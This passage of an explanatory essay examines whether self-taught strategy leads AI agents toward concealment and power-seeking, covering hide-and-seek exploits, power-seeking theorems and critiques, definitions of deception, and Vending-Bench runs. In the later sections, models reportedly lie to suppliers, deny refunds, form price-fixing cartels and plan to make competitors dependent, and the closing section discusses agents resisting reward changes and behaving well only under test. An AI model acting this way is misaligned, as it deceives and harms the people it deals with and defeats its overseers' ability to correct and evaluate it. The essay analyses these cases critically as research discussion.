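3. The program replays the recorded moves, and the model corrects the code where its predictions are wrong.
4. If the game has hidden information, the model also writes an inference function. Given what a player has seen, this function produces a complete history of the game that could have led there.
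5. During play, a search algorithm uses the program to simulate many continuations and picks a move.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions and aims to train small models to write them. For the last step, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more simulations on promising moves, or a version designed for information sets.

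The inference function is the difficult part. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker checks with a queen and the opponent bets. Under the rules, the opponent must hold the jack or the king, so a function that picks one at random always gives a possible history. But an opponent at equilibrium bets every king and only a third of the jacks, so the card is a king 75% of the time.

With the random guess, calling appears to break even and folding loses a chip, so the search would call with every queen. An opponent could exploit this by never bluffing. With the right probabilities, calling and folding are equally good. The 75% depends on how the opponent plays, so it can't be derived from the rules alone. Ataraxos's belief network learns such probabilities from games its own policy played.

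Lehrach and colleagues tested the approach on ten games, five with hidden information and five without. Four were invented for the study, and these are the most informative because the language model could not have read strategy advice for them.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the basic experiment in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, with programs that predicted every tested move correctly. The search won by wide margins against the same language model choosing moves directly, including 29 games to 1 in Connect Four. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. Neither game has hidden information, so the results confirm the value of the simulator and search but do not test the inference function.

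As the paper's title indicates, a program that passes its checks can still play badly. This could happen, for example, if the recorded games don't cover every situation. If nobody in the sampled games of Kuhn poker ever bet after a check, a program could get the rules for that bet wrong and still match every record. The search would then plan with the wrong rules whenever it considered that bet.

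Here, the language model mostly contributes an ability, learned from human text, to read rules and write code. The simulator it writes contains no more strategy than the one a person wrote for Ataraxos. In the version by Lehrach and colleagues, though, the language model also writes formulas that estimate how good a position is, which are strategic advice like Stockfish's old evaluation formula. Without them, the moves would come from the rules and the search alone.

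This method does not learn from play, since its search starts afresh in each game. In principle, the same simulator could train a network by self-play, and the language model would then only replace the programmer. Speed could be an obstacle, because Sokota and colleagues needed millions of moves per second for Stratego, far more than ordinary Python code can simulate.

Language models can also write the strategy itself as a program. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, language models wrote poker bots over five rounds of revision, and the bots then played in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's bots did best. Any betting knowledge in the bots came from the language models that wrote them, so the bots resemble Human.exe more than Ataraxos.

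### Rewriting the learning algorithm

The language model in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) plays no games and writes no strategy. It edits the code of the algorithms that learn strategies. The method uses AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, and starts from standard versions of CFR and policy-space response oracles (PSRO). In each round:

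1. AlphaEvolve picks one of the programs found so far, favoring those with good scores.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the program's code and a request to change it so that exploitability falls.
3. The new program runs on a set of small games, and its score is the exploitability it reaches at the end.
4. If the program works, it joins the collection.

Small changes to these algorithms can matter a great deal, as the step from CFR to CFR+ showed. Researchers found the settings of discounted CFR by experiment, and AlphaEvolve automates this kind of work.

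Gemini's suggestions draw on whatever its training data included about game theory and programming, but the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of good play. An algorithm found this way contains no advice about any particular game, so it can learn one from the rules alone, as CFR does. But because it was selected over many rounds on the same few small games, it could be too closely fitted to them and needs to be tested on others, preferably much larger ones.

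## What self-taught strategy implies for agents with long-run goals

Ataraxos learned to disguise its pieces and to stall when it was behind, although its training rewarded only the results of games. A common worry about AI agents is that something similar could happen when they pursue a goal among people for months or years, such as making a company profitable. The argument has four steps:

1. Training that rewards only a final result can produce intermediate aims that nobody specified.
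2. When information is hidden, concealment is often one of those aims.
3. An agent with a long-run goal among people faces hidden information. People don't know everything the agent knows or plans, and their decisions affect whether it succeeds.
4. Such an agent may therefore learn to conceal things or gather resources, although nobody asked it to.

The games support the first two steps, but the second holds only when the players' interests conflict, because hidden information doesn't otherwise make concealment useful. In Hanabi, where all players share one score, programs learn codes that reveal as much as possible. So an agent whose goals match its users' goals has no reason to hide anything from them, though it may still have reasons to hide things from suppliers or competitors. An agent does have a reason to hide what it is doing from its users if they would stop it once they knew.

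### Hide-and-seek

The second player's bluff in Kuhn poker, worth a ninth of a chip per hand, is about the simplest example of a useful tactic that the rules never mention. In a more elaborate example from OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) had teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers compete in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. After a preparation period in which the seekers couldn't move, the hiders received +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

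| New strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | few |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | about 100 million |
| Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | about 380 million |
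| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Riding a box, which they call "surfing", works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent holds on to the box beneath it, the box moves too. OpenAI's blog post about the experiment describes stranger exploits, such as some hiders getting rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outer walls.

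This is good evidence for the first step of the argument. The hiders learned to keep tools from the seekers, which nobody had rewarded, but only after the seekers had learned to use those tools. It is little evidence for the second step, because staying out of sight was the stated goal of the game. The agents also received rewards throughout the game, which makes learning easier than receiving a single result at the end.

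The exploits also show that agents learn to succeed under the rules as programmed. In a simulated physical world, unlike in Stratego, those rules can differ from what the designers intended. Baker and colleagues had to add a penalty of −10 for leaving the play area to stop agents from running too far away.

An agent can also keep pursuing an intermediate aim after it stops being useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

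### A theorem about keeping options open

Locking up ramps is useful in one game. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether some intermediate aims are useful for most goals. It studies Markov decision processes, where an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. The agent always knows its state, so nothing is hidden.

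Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three possible endings in six ways. Switching off is best in two of them, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had ten places to stay, and the eleven endings all had different values, switching off would be best in one in eleven of the possible assignments.

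The general result is about actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabeled, then the first action is optimal for at least as many assignments of rewards as the second. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, with rewards shrinking by a factor of γ at each step. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

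"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies a version of its result to Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas surviving leaves thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is exactly optimal and that the agent sees the whole state, which no player does in a game of hidden information. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they did not prove it. They also only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet understand when seeking power, as they define it, takes power from others.

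*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimality. It shows that similar tendencies arise in many decision-making methods, provided they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting can direct them toward different outcomes.

### Objections to the theorem

Turner himself has become one of the critics. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorem, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning. In PPO, for example, rewards determine which actions become more likely during training, but it doesn't follow that the trained network has the goal of maximizing reward.

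One of Thorstad's three further objections is that the theorem is mostly about avoiding shutdown, but catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Another objection is that the count depends on how we divide the situation into states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state in the example above with twenty harmless states that the agent can move between but never escape. If the room has ten places to stay, ending up in one of the harmless states is now best for two thirds of the assignments. If the theorem predicts behavior, designers can make agents harmless just by adding states like these. A sensible agent might treat the twenty states as one, but in that case counting states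 is not a good way to predict its behavior.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, no matter how many other sets of values are possible. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but this doesn't mean that the person came close to becoming one. Upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and training does the same for an AI system.

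These objections are convincing against using the theorem as a forecast. They are weaker against the argument from games, which doesn't rely on counting reward functions. The hiders locked up the ramps because doing so had worked in training. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

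### What games provide and the world does not

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games. A person playing nonstop would need about 9,300 years to play that many half-hour games. An agent that runs a real company learns its final result once a year, so it can't discover a concealment strategy by the same trial and error. It would have to learn one from a simulator, shorter tasks, or what people have written.

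A simulator can reproduce Stratego exactly, but simulating a market requires assumptions about how customers and competitors behave. Sokota and colleagues mention financial markets, military conflict and negotiations as settings with hidden information. MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI* quotes *Ars Technica*'s objection that such problems usually lack the fixed rules and clear winners of board games. The researchers reply that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it.

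That reply is fair if a person checks the results before acting on them. Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's designers, told the Polish broadcaster RMF24 that a human must have the final say and that people must first be able to assess the reasons for the program's decisions. The reply is less reassuring when an agent acts on its own. Box surfing was an excellent strategy in the simplified model but would be useless with real boxes, and a strategy that works in a simulated market could fail in a real one in the same way.

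The reward also differs. Only winning matters in Stratego, so a program can safely ignore everything else, but a company's profit leaves out most of what people care about, including whether the company made it honestly. This makes the worry more serious, because an agent trained only on profit would have no reason to avoid making it dishonestly.

### When is a bluff a deception?

In a 2024 paper in *Patterns*, Peter Park and colleagues surveyed examples of deception by AI systems. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The definition does not require the system to have beliefs or intentions. Their examples include Pluribus's bluffs in poker, AlphaStar's feints in StarCraft II, and cases in which language models misled people.

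Park and colleagues' main example is Cicero, the Diplomacy program that negotiates in English. Meta had described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. They found a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England. It then promised England support in the North Sea and told Germany that England had been fooled. In another game, after an outage took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

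Diplomacy allows players to lie, and everyone who plays it knows this, so Cicero did nothing wrong by the standards of the game. But Meta had claimed that Cicero was mostly honest, and the rules of the game don't support that claim. Cicero also chooses its moves afresh each turn, so a broken promise may reflect a change of plan rather than a lie. That doesn't explain the promise to England, because Cicero had already planned the attack when it made the promise.

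Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a false claim that it does not itself believe. Ward and colleagues define belief by behavior, because nobody can read beliefs directly from a program. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, so that some other action would have been just as good if the effect were guaranteed anyway.

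Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker bets with the jack and the first player folds a queen. The first player acted as if facing a king, and the second player bet to cause this, knowing the card was a jack. This appears to meet all three of Ward and colleagues' conditions, so a successful bluff can count as deception even under a strict definition.

But the first player in this example isn't misled on average. At equilibrium, the second player has a king three out of four times they bet, and a first player who knows the second player's policy assigns exactly that probability. The bluffs make bets less informative without making the first player's probabilities wrong. Cicero's promise to England, by contrast, was useful only because England thought it was more reliable than it was.

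Poker players accept that their opponents will bluff, but a user who asks an agent for a progress report hasn't agreed to be deceived. A program that bluffs at cards therefore may or may not be honest elsewhere. Ataraxos can't provide evidence about this, because its network can only arrange and move Stratego pieces. Language models might provide some, since the same model that lies to the villagers in Werewolf also answers users' questions.

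### The optimistic case

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should learn much more from its own actions. They think training on human text is approaching its limits and can't lead far beyond what people already know. Future agents would learn from long streams of experience, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

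Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for a long time, but they also expect safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can notice that its behavior is upsetting people and change it. People could also gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it does much harm. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company built around learning from experience, which shows how seriously he takes the idea but isn't evidence that it works.

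Better evidence comes from driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator that can generate 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. One policy controlled all the simulated road users and learned from 1.6 billion kilometers of driving, without any human examples. It achieved the best results on three driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded human traffic. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents (collisions or leaving the road).

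Gigaflow's designers rewarded it for things such as reaching destinations, avoiding collisions and staying in lane, rather than for a single final result, so people specified much of what counts as driving well. The results also all come from simulation. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps, where all road users had the same dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians different dynamics, rewards and goals.

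*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* used an approach similar to Gigaflow's in an open simulator, with the eventual aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but its policies did not reach Gigaflow's level. It also changed the training process, so it was not an exact replication. Earlier self-play drivers received lists of the positions of roads and vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses simulated camera images instead.

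*SPACeR* (2025) identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that drivers trained by self-play can behave in ways people don't expect and may therefore fail to coordinate with them safely. The same problem arises in Hanabi and Diplomacy, and some researchers solve it the same way, by keeping the policy close to human behavior during training.

Driving shows that self-play can work outside board games when a fast simulator exists. It provides little evidence about long-run goals or concealment, because each trip is short and drivers usually benefit from making their intentions clear.

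### Simulated businesses

The most direct evidence on long-run goals comes from Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. According to TechFeed, each model starts with $500, is scored only on its final bank balance, and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

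Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs in February 2026, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance after one year. Claude World describes some of its tactics. It avoided paying refunds and later listed this among its successful strategies. It falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it organized its three competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

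Later models behaved differently from one another:

- *GPT-5.5* beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it did so with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in this comparison.
- *Claude Opus 4.8* still took part in some price-fixing, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no cases of the deception or power-seeking seen in earlier Claude models. It also earned less than they had.
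- *Claude Fable 5* returned to the old tactics, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It invented a competing offer to put pressure on a supplier, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 while running a business alone. TechFeed reports results of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3 in an Arena round that month. The models knew that their competitors were AI systems, but not which ones.

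Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol behaved in this round. All three models were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. The one-cent cut reduced its profit per bottle by only 1.5% but gave customers a reason to choose its machine.

Sol's offer worked only because the others trusted it, so it is closer to Cicero's promise than to a poker bluff. The plan to make a competitor dependent is a clear case of seeking power as a means to another goal. Both are examples of the behavior the argument predicts, but they support its last step less than they seem to.

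First, the models did not discover these tactics by playing the game millions of times, because their parameters stay fixed during the test. They may have learned them from human writing, which is full of examples of cartels and hard bargaining. Other parts of their training may also have encouraged such behavior, but Vending-Bench can't show which ones.

Opus 4.6 had also been assigned the goal of gathering money. Nobody told it to lie, but it could have read "whatever it takes" as permission. Comparing the same model with and without an instruction to be honest and obey the law would show how much the wording matters. Turner makes a related distinction in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He worries about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects, but sees no good evidence that language models would become an existential threat without such instructions.

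The models may also have treated the test as a game, in which lying to a simulated supplier harms nobody. If so, they might behave better in a real business. But *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Andon Labs' co-founder is unsure whether models reliably distinguish simulation from reality in a way that restrains them.

Vending-Bench does show that a model can give the right answer and still act badly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models are less likely to pursue a badly specified goal at all costs. Current models could surely explain why lying to suppliers is wrong, but several of them lied when it was profitable. These lies are still very far from the catastrophic behavior Thorstad discusses.

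Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the same company and faced the same kind of test within weeks of each other, but only one lied. A long-run goal and hidden information therefore don't make deception inevitable. It is less clear whether honesty costs money, since Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less, while GPT-5.5 apparently also behaved better and still won.

### A proposal not to build some agents

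In the 2024 *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drew a much stronger conclusion about long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. An agent that maximizes its reward has a reason to stop people from withholding that reward. If it were capable enough, the surest way to do so might be to take control away from them.

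They argue that safety tests can't solve this problem. A capable agent could recognize a test and behave well until it ended, or fail to recognize it and do real harm during the test. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Because tests can't safely determine which agents are too capable, regulators would estimate the resources needed to build such an agent, such as computing power, and monitor developers who have them.

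The argument assumes an agent that aims to maximize its reward, but as Turner points out, reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce one. Cohen and colleagues could reply that developers select agents that get high rewards, so the most successful ones may behave as if this were their aim, whether or not it is. Nobody knows how closely future agents will resemble reward maximizers.

A limit based on resources would also be hard to keep up to date. DeepNash cost millions of dollars to train, and three years later Ataraxos reached a higher level of play for less than $8,000. Long-term planning in the real world is a different problem from Stratego, but if the cost of training agents to do it fell similarly, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered many developers.

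The proposal would also rule out the most capable versions of the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build, and any good they might do. The two sides disagree most sharply about whether people could correct such agents. Silver and Sutton expect people to adjust an agent's reward when it causes problems. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent would try to prevent this, because a new reward could leave it with less of what it currently pursues. Game-playing programs provide no evidence on this disagreement, since none can affect its own training.

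If Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, bad results are stronger evidence than good ones. Fable 5's lies show that it will lie in at least some circumstances. Opus 4.8's better record could mean that it is more honest, or that it behaves well when it suspects a test. Nothing in Andon Labs' account suggests the second explanation, but a simulation alone can't rule it out.
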